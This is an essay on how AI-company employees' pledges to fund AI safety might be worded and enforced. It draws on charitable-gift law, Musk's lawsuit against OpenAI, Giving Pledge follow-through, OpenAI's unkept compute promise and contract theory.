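Anthropic can make pledges with narrower terms. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, using a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. Outsiders can easily check this pledge because it fixes an amount, a period and a region.

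### What American law enforces

A promise to give is legally weaker than a completed gift. American courts traditionally enforce a promise only if the person who made it received something in exchange or if someone reasonably relied on it, though some states enforce charitable pledges more readily. Suppose an engineer signs a letter promising $50,000 to a named research group, and the group hires an assistant because of it. The group might have a claim if she doesn't pay. A pledge to support only "safety causes" would be harder to enforce, partly because no group could show that she had promised it anything.

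A charity can spend an unrestricted gift on any of its charitable purposes. A donor who wants more control has to make a restricted gift, with a stated purpose that the charity agrees to follow. The terms usually cover what happens if that purpose becomes impossible. In a sample gift letter from Stanford, any remaining money then goes to the university's general purposes, with consideration for the donor's special interest. A donor who restricted a gift to one method of aligning AI might therefore support something else after researchers abandoned the method.

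The trustee of a charitable trust has a legal duty to use the trust's property for its charitable purpose. People can create such a trust without using the word "trust", but they have to show clearly enough that they intended to impose that duty. State attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts and restrictions on gifts. Whether the donor can also sue depends on the state and on the terms of the gift.

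These rules bind a charity to the purpose the donor wrote down. If the purpose is "AI safety research", a group that publishes a method for making AI more obedient has complied, even if companies use the method to release more powerful systems sooner.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have shown how clearly a donor must state a purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Murray and Andhov (2026) write in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to develop AI for humanity's benefit, free of commercial pressure. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which suggests that most of the $1 billion never arrived as donations.

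Musk had thought about how his money would be used before he gave it to OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages from 2015 in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk eventually gave $38 million.

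OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it created a company whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion. In October 2025, after almost a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI reorganized again. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity and took a 26% stake in the public benefit corporation that does the commercial work.

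Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The defendants replied that his donations weren't specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier. They also pointed out that the nonprofit held a stake worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

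The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, never settled whether there was a trust. In March 2025, when she refused to block the reorganization before trial, she called it debatable whether Musk's emails and other statements were enough to create one. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), she also refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because the two sides disagreed about when the alleged breach happened. Musk dated it to Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI argued that the three-year limit had run out, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the commercial company was created in 2019.

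After a three-week trial in the spring of 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the decision substantive, arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal to address only the timing of the claims.

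The outcome therefore doesn't establish that vague gifts create no trust, but it shows what a donor may have to go through to find out whether a gift created one. Musk gave to a named organization, discussed its direction with the people running it, and could pay for years of litigation. An employee who gives $50,000 and becomes unhappy with the results could not realistically do the same. Murray and Andhov similarly conclude that it is hard to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their missions.

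OpenAI's internal safeguard, the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive, didn't work much better. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. Under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, he returned within five days and most of the board left.

A clearer promise to remain a nonprofit would have helped Musk's case, but it would not have settled a safety donor's main question, which is whether the gift made the world safer. Gonzalez Rogers limited both sides' arguments about AI safety because the trial concerned an alleged breach of trust, not whether AI damages humanity. A court can decide whether OpenAI broke the terms of a gift without considering the gift's effect on safety.

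### How often people keep their word

Nobody can yet measure how many of Anthropic's founders and employees will follow through on their pledges. The closest comparison to the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Billionaires who sign it make a moral commitment, which no court enforces, to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills.

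Fifteen years after the Giving Pledge began, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, examined how much its signers had given. It found that only one couple among the living American signers from 2010, John and Laura Arnold, had given away at least half of their wealth. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given away at least half. The Giving Pledge objected that the analysis was misleading and relied on incomplete data. Living signers still have time, since the pledge lets them wait until their deaths to give.

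The result depends heavily on how giving and wealth are counted. Suppose a billionaire signs with $10 billion, gives away $5 billion and keeps the rest invested until it grows to $20 billion. She has given half of what she had when she signed, but only a fifth of the $25 billion she has given or still owns. If the $5 billion went to her own foundation, most of it may still be in the stock market. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects more urgency from people who made their money in AI.

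Giving What We Can's members have to give every year, so they can't leave the decision to their wills. Members record their own donations, which makes fulfilment hard to measure, because someone who stops recording may still be giving. In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, Giving What We Can found that fewer members recorded donations as the years passed, but those who continued gave more, so the average did not fall. It estimated that a new pledge generates a little over $20,000 for highly effective charities, after subtracting what it thought members would have given anyway. That subtraction relies on members' own guesses, and the organization was evaluating itself.

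This is moderately good news about whether donors will give the amount they pledge to AI safety. People who give every year seem to keep their pledges more often than people who can postpone. But a fulfilment rate measures only whether the money left the donor's account.

Stating a precise purpose doesn't guarantee that a pledge will be kept. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It named the team responsible and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

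The promise also bound OpenAI less than it seemed to. OpenAI hadn't made clear whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end, so the company could provide far less than an equal share in the first year without breaking its word. The 20% was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller part of the total as the company added more. If the total grew eightfold, the same amount would be 2.5%. Outsiders couldn't track any of this because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had or how much the team was using.

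## Pledges written to constrain more

An employee who wants a stricter pledge than the one proposed on LessWrong has to decide which terms to tighten, and that depends on what the pledge is for.

One participant in the discussion listed four possible purposes: resisting the gradual acceptance of bad practice, showing trustworthiness, resisting pressure from an employer, and doing good by one's own standards.

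Some evidence suggests that gradual acceptance is a real problem. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) quotes an interview with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own work as safe as they can. This is one former employee's impression after four months at the company, but if he is right, a pledge about donations would hardly help, because it gives nobody a reason to question what happens at work.

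A pledge can serve one purpose and fail at another. Suppose an engineer promises $50,000 a year to a research group she admires. Her colleagues can look into the group, so the promise is some evidence of her good faith. But the group may lose that money if she resigns, which makes it harder for her to stand up to her employer. If she instead gives the money to an opera house she never visits, she can resign without hurting anything she cares about, but her donation does nothing about AI.

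### Promises about the work itself

Gao's pledge covers safety researchers' daily work. Signers would not work on capabilities. Before starting any project, even one the company described as safety work, they would consider whether it would do more good than harm, and they would turn it down if it wouldn't. They would also resist turning to capabilities work or "fake safety" as an easier way to win promotion and respect. Gao later added that signers should keep in touch with people outside the leading companies whose views on safety they respect, and let those people criticize their plans.

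Gao said that he had followed roughly these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI, which suggests that someone can keep such a pledge while working at a leading company. But signers have to judge for themselves which projects are net positive. One commenter expected the pledge to do more good than harm overall, but warned that leaving this to signers would encourage motivated reasoning about whether their work was harmful. Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, says he reasoned this way for years, playing down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

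Another commenter thought refusing capabilities work was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a lot of good. This commenter proposed that signers instead pledge to take on a project only if its good, minus any harm from faster capabilities, came close to the most they could do. Someone replied that people naturally overestimate the good they do and underestimate their contribution to capabilities, and preferred Gao's version because it pushes against that bias.

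Suppose a researcher can either study how AI systems deceive people, which does 3 units of good and no harm, or develop a training method that does 10 units of good but also speeds up AI. She sees only half of the method's harm. The table assumes the method counts as capabilities work under Gao's pledge.

| True harm from the method | True value of the method | Value she sees | Her choice under the rival wording | Her choice under Gao's ban | Better choice |
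|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | +8 | Method | Study | Method |
| 12 | −2 | +4 | Method | Study | Study |

The ban results in 3 fewer units of good in the first case and prevents a loss of 5 in the second. If she doubled every harm she noticed, she would choose correctly both times. But the same correction would mislead a researcher who had already judged the harm accurately. In the first case, that researcher would value the method at +2 after doubling the harm and choose the study.

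Gao's later addition is one of the most useful parts of the pledge because outside critics could correct her estimate directly. It would work less well for signers who respect only people who already agree with them.

A different commenter suggested that people worried about AI risk promise not to seek jobs at the leading companies, which would keep them away from the pressure. The commenter thought this promise would be especially useful if many people made it, because each would then know that others were worried enough to change their behavior. Bengio goes further and asks people who prioritize safety to leave these companies, though he accepts that insiders have more information and resources to bring about change. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR and argues that competition pushes every leading company to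 invest too little in safety.

When someone pledges not to join an AI company, the company can hire someone else. One commenter expected the average replacement to be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks, and thought a company without worried staff would disclose fewer problems. Another replied that a fair comparison would include what people could achieve with the same effort outside the company, and thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. People who would never get an offer can also sign without giving anything up, so the number of signatures might be a poor measure of how many researchers the companies had lost.

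The conditional pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* takes effect only once enough people at every leading company have signed, a condition that is meant to deal with rivals' responses. Until then, the organizers would keep names confidential and publish only a running count for each unnamed company. According to the proposal, signers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A commenter estimated that companies less trustworthy than the leaders were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part.

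### Making pay matter less

The participant who listed the four purposes also proposed the pledge to "burn" pay, under which a signer would give nearly everything they earned above about $100,000 to an ineffective charity. The participant thought no other donation pledge would make pressure much easier to resist.

Suppose an engineer earning $400,000 objects to a product launch, and her manager hints that she would get a $50,000 raise if she dropped the objection. With a 10% pledge, she would keep $45,000 of the raise before tax and her favorite safety group would get $5,000. If she has promised to burn everything above $100,000, neither she nor the group would gain from the raise.

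Pledged stock can also give an employee a reason to protect the company's share price. Canelakes points out that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. Suppose an employee has pledged $1 million in stock and the company has matched it three to one, so charities she chose will receive $4 million in shares. If she publicly criticizes the company and the price falls by 10%, those charities lose $400,000.

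The job applicant promised to donate any extra pay from joining a leading company's safety team. Almost immediately, his gut attraction to the job weakened considerably, even though he didn't have an offer and had thought he cared little about money. He could detect the effect only by comparing how he felt about the job with and without the pay. This is one person's account of his own mind, but it suggests that money can influence people even when they feel indifferent to it. Someone replied that wanting a higher income can be good for people who would use the money well. The applicant agreed that this was usually true, but made an exception for jobs where the pay might reward people for doing harm.

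Giving up the money can also make a person more credible. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." An employee who burned most of her pay could make a similar claim while keeping her job, if the promise covered her shares as well as her salary.

Burning the money gives up a lot of good if the donor has good judgment. At Ruth's average of +1.9 per dollar, donating the engineer's $300,000 would do $570,000 worth of good. At Owen's average of −0.9, burning it would prevent $270,000 worth of harm. Burning the money also leaves in place other reasons to please an employer, such as interesting work and the respect of colleagues.

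### Tighter terms for donations

Someone who would rather fund safety work can promise the money to named recipients. This removes most of the difference between donors like Ruth and Owen, and it may give the recipients a legal claim. But what the money does then depends on who chose the recipients and how well they chose.

Donors can also exclude some uses of their money, as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund does with lobbying and political giving. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it "hard to talk about any of this because it's all so abstract", as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). A safety donor could choose more relevant exclusions, such as groups that sell training data to AI developers. Excluding work that companies would otherwise fund would reduce how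 much donations replace company spending, though donors would often have to guess which work that was.

A donor who doesn't know the right recipients in advance can specify who will choose them. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains a central idea in the theory of incomplete contracts, that a contract which can't cover every future situation has to settle who decides if the parties disagree. An employee of an AI company could give an independent grantmaker the right to choose recipients for several years, because she would still control the money if she could switch grantmakers whenever she disliked a decision.

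The grantmaker's mistakes would then affect every donor who had made the same choice. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, the payments company, that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. One percent of that would be $370 million, almost twice the upper estimate of current safety spending from the LessWrong discussion. If one grantmaker controlled that $370 million, its blind spots could shape the whole field. Donors could reduce that risk by dividing their money among grantmakers who disagree with one another.

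Publishing a case for each gift before making it would be easiest for careful donors like Ruth. Readers could point out mistakes, and a funder who had rejected the project could get in touch. Anthropic employees who are still waiting to sell or give away their shares have time to write these cases, but some might just write a persuasive case for a group they had already decided to support.

### How the pledges compare

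The table shows whether each pledge guards against four problems: donors with mistaken beliefs about AI, careless or insincere signers, poor projects, and responses by companies or other funders that undo the good. For pledges about work, "projects" means what the signer works on.

| Pledge | Mistaken beliefs | Poor signers | Poor projects | Others' responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague pledge | No | No | No | No |
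| Gao's pledge | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| No job at a leading company | No | Partly | No | No |
| Conditional pause | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Burning pay above $100,000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Named recipients | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Exclusions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Independent grantmaker | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Reasoning published first | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

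Nobody has tested these wordings, so the entries are judgments. Luc Brinkman, who suggested an "AI Safety Pledge" for people moving into safety careers, was still asking for simple ways to test whether it would be useful.

Burning money scores highest in this table because the money never reaches an AI project, so it can't pay for research that speeds up AI or for new safety work that companies could use as a reason to cut their own. It also pays for no other safety work, so a high score doesn't mean that a pledge does much good. Burning money gets only "Partly" for signers because a large sacrifice is evidence of commitment but not of good judgment.

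Named recipients and independent grantmakers are marked "Yes" for signers because Owen's money would go to the same place as Ruth's. But naming a recipient publicly may increase displacement, because other funders can see the gift coming and reduce their own. A grantmaker who talks to those funders can look for projects they don't plan to support.

The last column has the fewest good scores because signers control only their own work and money. The conditional pause gets "Partly" there because it covers rival companies, but only those whose staff sign. It also gets "Partly" for signers because signing requires little of them if the pause never happens.

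### What precision costs

A vague pledge leaves too much open, but a very precise one can force people to do something that no longer makes sense. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) observes that it is often impractical to specify everything that might happen. The paper is about trade between businesses, but a donor planning ten years of AI safety grants has the same problem.

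Hart and Moore's later paper, *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), weighs the drawbacks of flexible and rigid contracts. It distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract from performance within its spirit. A judge can determine whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not how good the cake was. Hart and Moore assume that when a contract allows several outcomes, each side feels entitled to the best one for itself, and that someone who gets less will hold back a little, perhaps by using cheaper ingredients.

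Suppose the contract allows any price from $8,000 to $10,000. At a price of *p*, the customer feels cheated of *p* − 8,000 and the caterer of 10,000 − *p*. If each retaliates by costing the other a fraction *θ* of that amount, the total loss is

*θ* × [(*p* − 8,000) + (10,000 − *p*)] = *θ* × 2,000.

When *θ* is 0.5, they lose $1,000 whatever price they settle on. A fixed price of $9,000 would prevent this. But if the caterer's costs rose to $9,500, she would refuse to do the job at that price, even if the customer valued the meal at $12,000. They would lose a deal worth $2,500 to avoid a $1,000 loss from bad feeling. In an experiment by Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), participants held back much less under rigid contracts than under flexible ones.

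The comparison is loose because a donor isn't selling anything to her colleagues, but they can still disagree about what a vague pledge entitles them to expect. An engineer who loves mathematics might think a grant for abstract theory clearly counts as safety work, while colleagues who expect dangerous systems within two years feel misled. Naming recipients would settle the argument, but a fixed list can quickly go out of date. An AI company employee who had promised METR ten years of donations could no longer keep that promise, because METR stopped accepting such gifts. A donor who named OpenAI in 2016 would have chosen a nonprofit laboratory that created a commercial company three years later.

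Exclusions also go out of date. Few donors in 2016 would have thought to exclude RLHF, since the best-known paper on it came out the following year. A broader clause, such as "nothing that speeds up AI", could cover methods nobody has invented yet, but the donor would have to decide each time what it meant. As with the tournament arbiter in *High-level actions don't screen off intent*, that discretion lets the donor's intentions and beliefs affect the result again.

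In Hart and Moore's model, people should be most willing to restrict the terms on which their interests clash most, such as price, and leave more freedom elsewhere. An employment contract, for example, can fix the wage and let the employer choose the tasks. A safety donor could similarly fix the amount and the deadline, and exclude any group that pays her or employs her relatives. She has less personal stake in which research method works best, so it would be safer to leave that open.

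Precise terms cause a different problem when they reward only what people can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered teachers whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teachers have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some may also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than performance pay when important parts of a job are hard to measure.

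A safety pledge could create the same incentive to meet a measure at the expense of useful work. If donors pledged to fund only groups that published a certain number of papers, researchers would have a reason to split one good paper into three weak ones. If donors required a low correlation with capabilities, researchers might choose projects that were easy to score over those likely to help.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also pointed out that employers can encourage a task without rewarding it, by restricting competing tasks or reducing the rewards for them. An employer can safely give a salesperson on commission more freedom to do personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed salary, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. Nobody can pay a reliable commission for reducing AI risk, so the theory gives some support to Gao's ban on capabilities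 work, which restricts a competing task, and to burning money, which reduces the reward for pleasing the company. In the original model, though, an employer sets and enforces the terms, while the signer of a pledge has to do both.

An engineer could combine several of these terms. She might promise a tenth of her pay every year to two independent grantmakers who disagree about AI, exclude groups that sell to AI developers, and publish why she chose the grantmakers. She could also fix the terms until a review in three years, so that she couldn't change them whenever a grant embarrassed her employer. Her money would be much less likely to do harm than under a vague pledge. But if her manager asked her to approve a reckless launch, none of these terms would make it easier to refuse, and she would need a separate promise about her work.
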